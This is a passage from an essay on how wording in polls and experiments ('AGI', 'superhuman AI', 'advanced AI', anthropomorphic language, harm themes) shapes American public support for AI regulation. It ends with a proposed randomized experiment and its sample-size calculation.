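Few respondents thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though they had read a statement about this happening within months or weeks. About half expected expert-level AI within two years, and about half expected superhuman AI within five.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) says that its poll covers systems people often call "AGI" and "superintelligence". That is a fair description of the systems, but the poll didn't use those terms, so it can't show how the public reacts to them. The institute also campaigns for the policies it polled about, and in the same month it published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a conditional ban. To its credit, it published the descriptions used in the poll, so readers can judge whether they are fair.

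The results so far, side by side, show less variation than one might expect from such different terms:

| Survey | Words in the question | Position | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | "Artificial general intelligence that is smarter than humans" | Ban its development | 63% |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | "AI systems that are smarter than humans" | Ban data centres large enough to train them | 64% |
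| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | "Expert-level AI" | Never develop it, or only once it is safe and controllable | 56% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | "Superhuman AI" | Never develop it, or only once it is safe and controllable | 64% |
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | "Advanced AI" | Pause development immediately until it is proven safe | 64% |

The similar percentages may be a coincidence, because the policies and dates differ. Still, a majority can favour strict limits without hearing either "AGI" or "superintelligence".

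### Experiments that change the words

In two experiments, with 397 and 622 participants, Langer and colleagues (2022) referred to automated decision-making systems by different terms, including "algorithm", "computer program" and "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them. However, the experiments dealt with software for ordinary decisions, not machines that might threaten humanity.

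Changing the language around the name may have much less effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested language that makes AI sound human. Four groups read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in one of two versions. One version said that nobody fully understood how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other said that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". A fifth group read unedited excerpts from articles warning of catastrophe. The final sample was 815 Americans, after the researchers removed people who did badly on a reading test.

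Participants answered questions before and after reading on five subjects, including whether humans might lose control of AI, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The human-sounding language made little or no difference to their answers. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect", so their result is positive evidence that any immediate effect is small. The articles about catastrophe changed people's views substantially, even though only 97 people read them, so the experiment was able to detect a change.

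The researchers work at universities and don't sell any AI product in the study, but they set out to examine an assumption that many critics of AI language rely on. They leave open the possibility that years of such language have an effect that one sitting doesn't. We can also infer little from the result about "AGI" and "superintelligence", because those terms normally refer to different machines, whereas "the model thinks" and "the model calculates" describe the same one.

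### Naming the harm

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) varied the harm described in a warning, not the term for the AI. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person saw each message about three times on average.

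Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last. Forcing people to choose between messages is useful because they can't call every one persuasive. But it produces only relative scores, which don't show how many people each message would persuade or how many would sign a real petition.

Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. One line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality lowered the whole score for mental health. According to the paper's summary, existential risk did worst in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

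The first two researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public in favour of regulating AI. They argue that campaigners should start with jobs and relationships, then use the resulting laws to reduce catastrophic risks too. They accept that early successes might lead only to shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, but their strategy gives them a reason to welcome these results.

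The test is consistent with Hoes and Gilardi's finding, described earlier, that headlines about existential risk make people more worried about it, because a reader can become more worried about extinction and still be more likely to sign a petition about jobs. For a campaigner who mainly wants signatures, the choice between "jobs" and "extinction" may matter more than the choice between "AGI" and "advanced AI", but nobody has tested both choices in the same experiment.

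### The missing experiment

A good test would have to separate the effect of the term from the effect of the system people imagine when they hear it. Researchers could randomly assign participants to six groups, two for each term. One group in each pair would see only the term, as in "AGI could cause a catastrophe within twenty years." The other would also read a description of a system far beyond human ability, which all three terms would cover.

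All participants would then answer the same questions about how likely a catastrophe is, when such a system might arrive, and whether they support a particular law. The researchers could also ask them to sign a real petition, because saying that one would sign is easier than signing. If answers varied by term only among the groups given no description, the main reason would be that people picture different machines when they read different terms, and a definition would fix the problem. If answers also varied among the groups that had read the same description, the names themselves would be affecting people.

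The experiment would need more people than most of the studies above. Suppose the researchers wanted to detect a difference as large as the one between 56% and 64% in the Bryson Gillette poll. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, each group would need:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.56 × 0.44 + 0.64 × 0.36) / 0.08² ≈ 584 people

Six groups would require about 3,500 people in total. Detecting a difference half as large would require about four times as many, or 14,000, and correcting for several comparisons would raise the number further. A small study that found no difference would therefore be weak evidence that none exists.

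The researchers should also ask participants in the groups without a description whether the term covers ChatGPT. American officials have used "super intelligence" for all AI since September 2026, so some people may now take the term to mean an ordinary chatbot. The experiment would have been simpler a year earlier, and it is now too late to measure what Americans understood by the word before the government changed its use.
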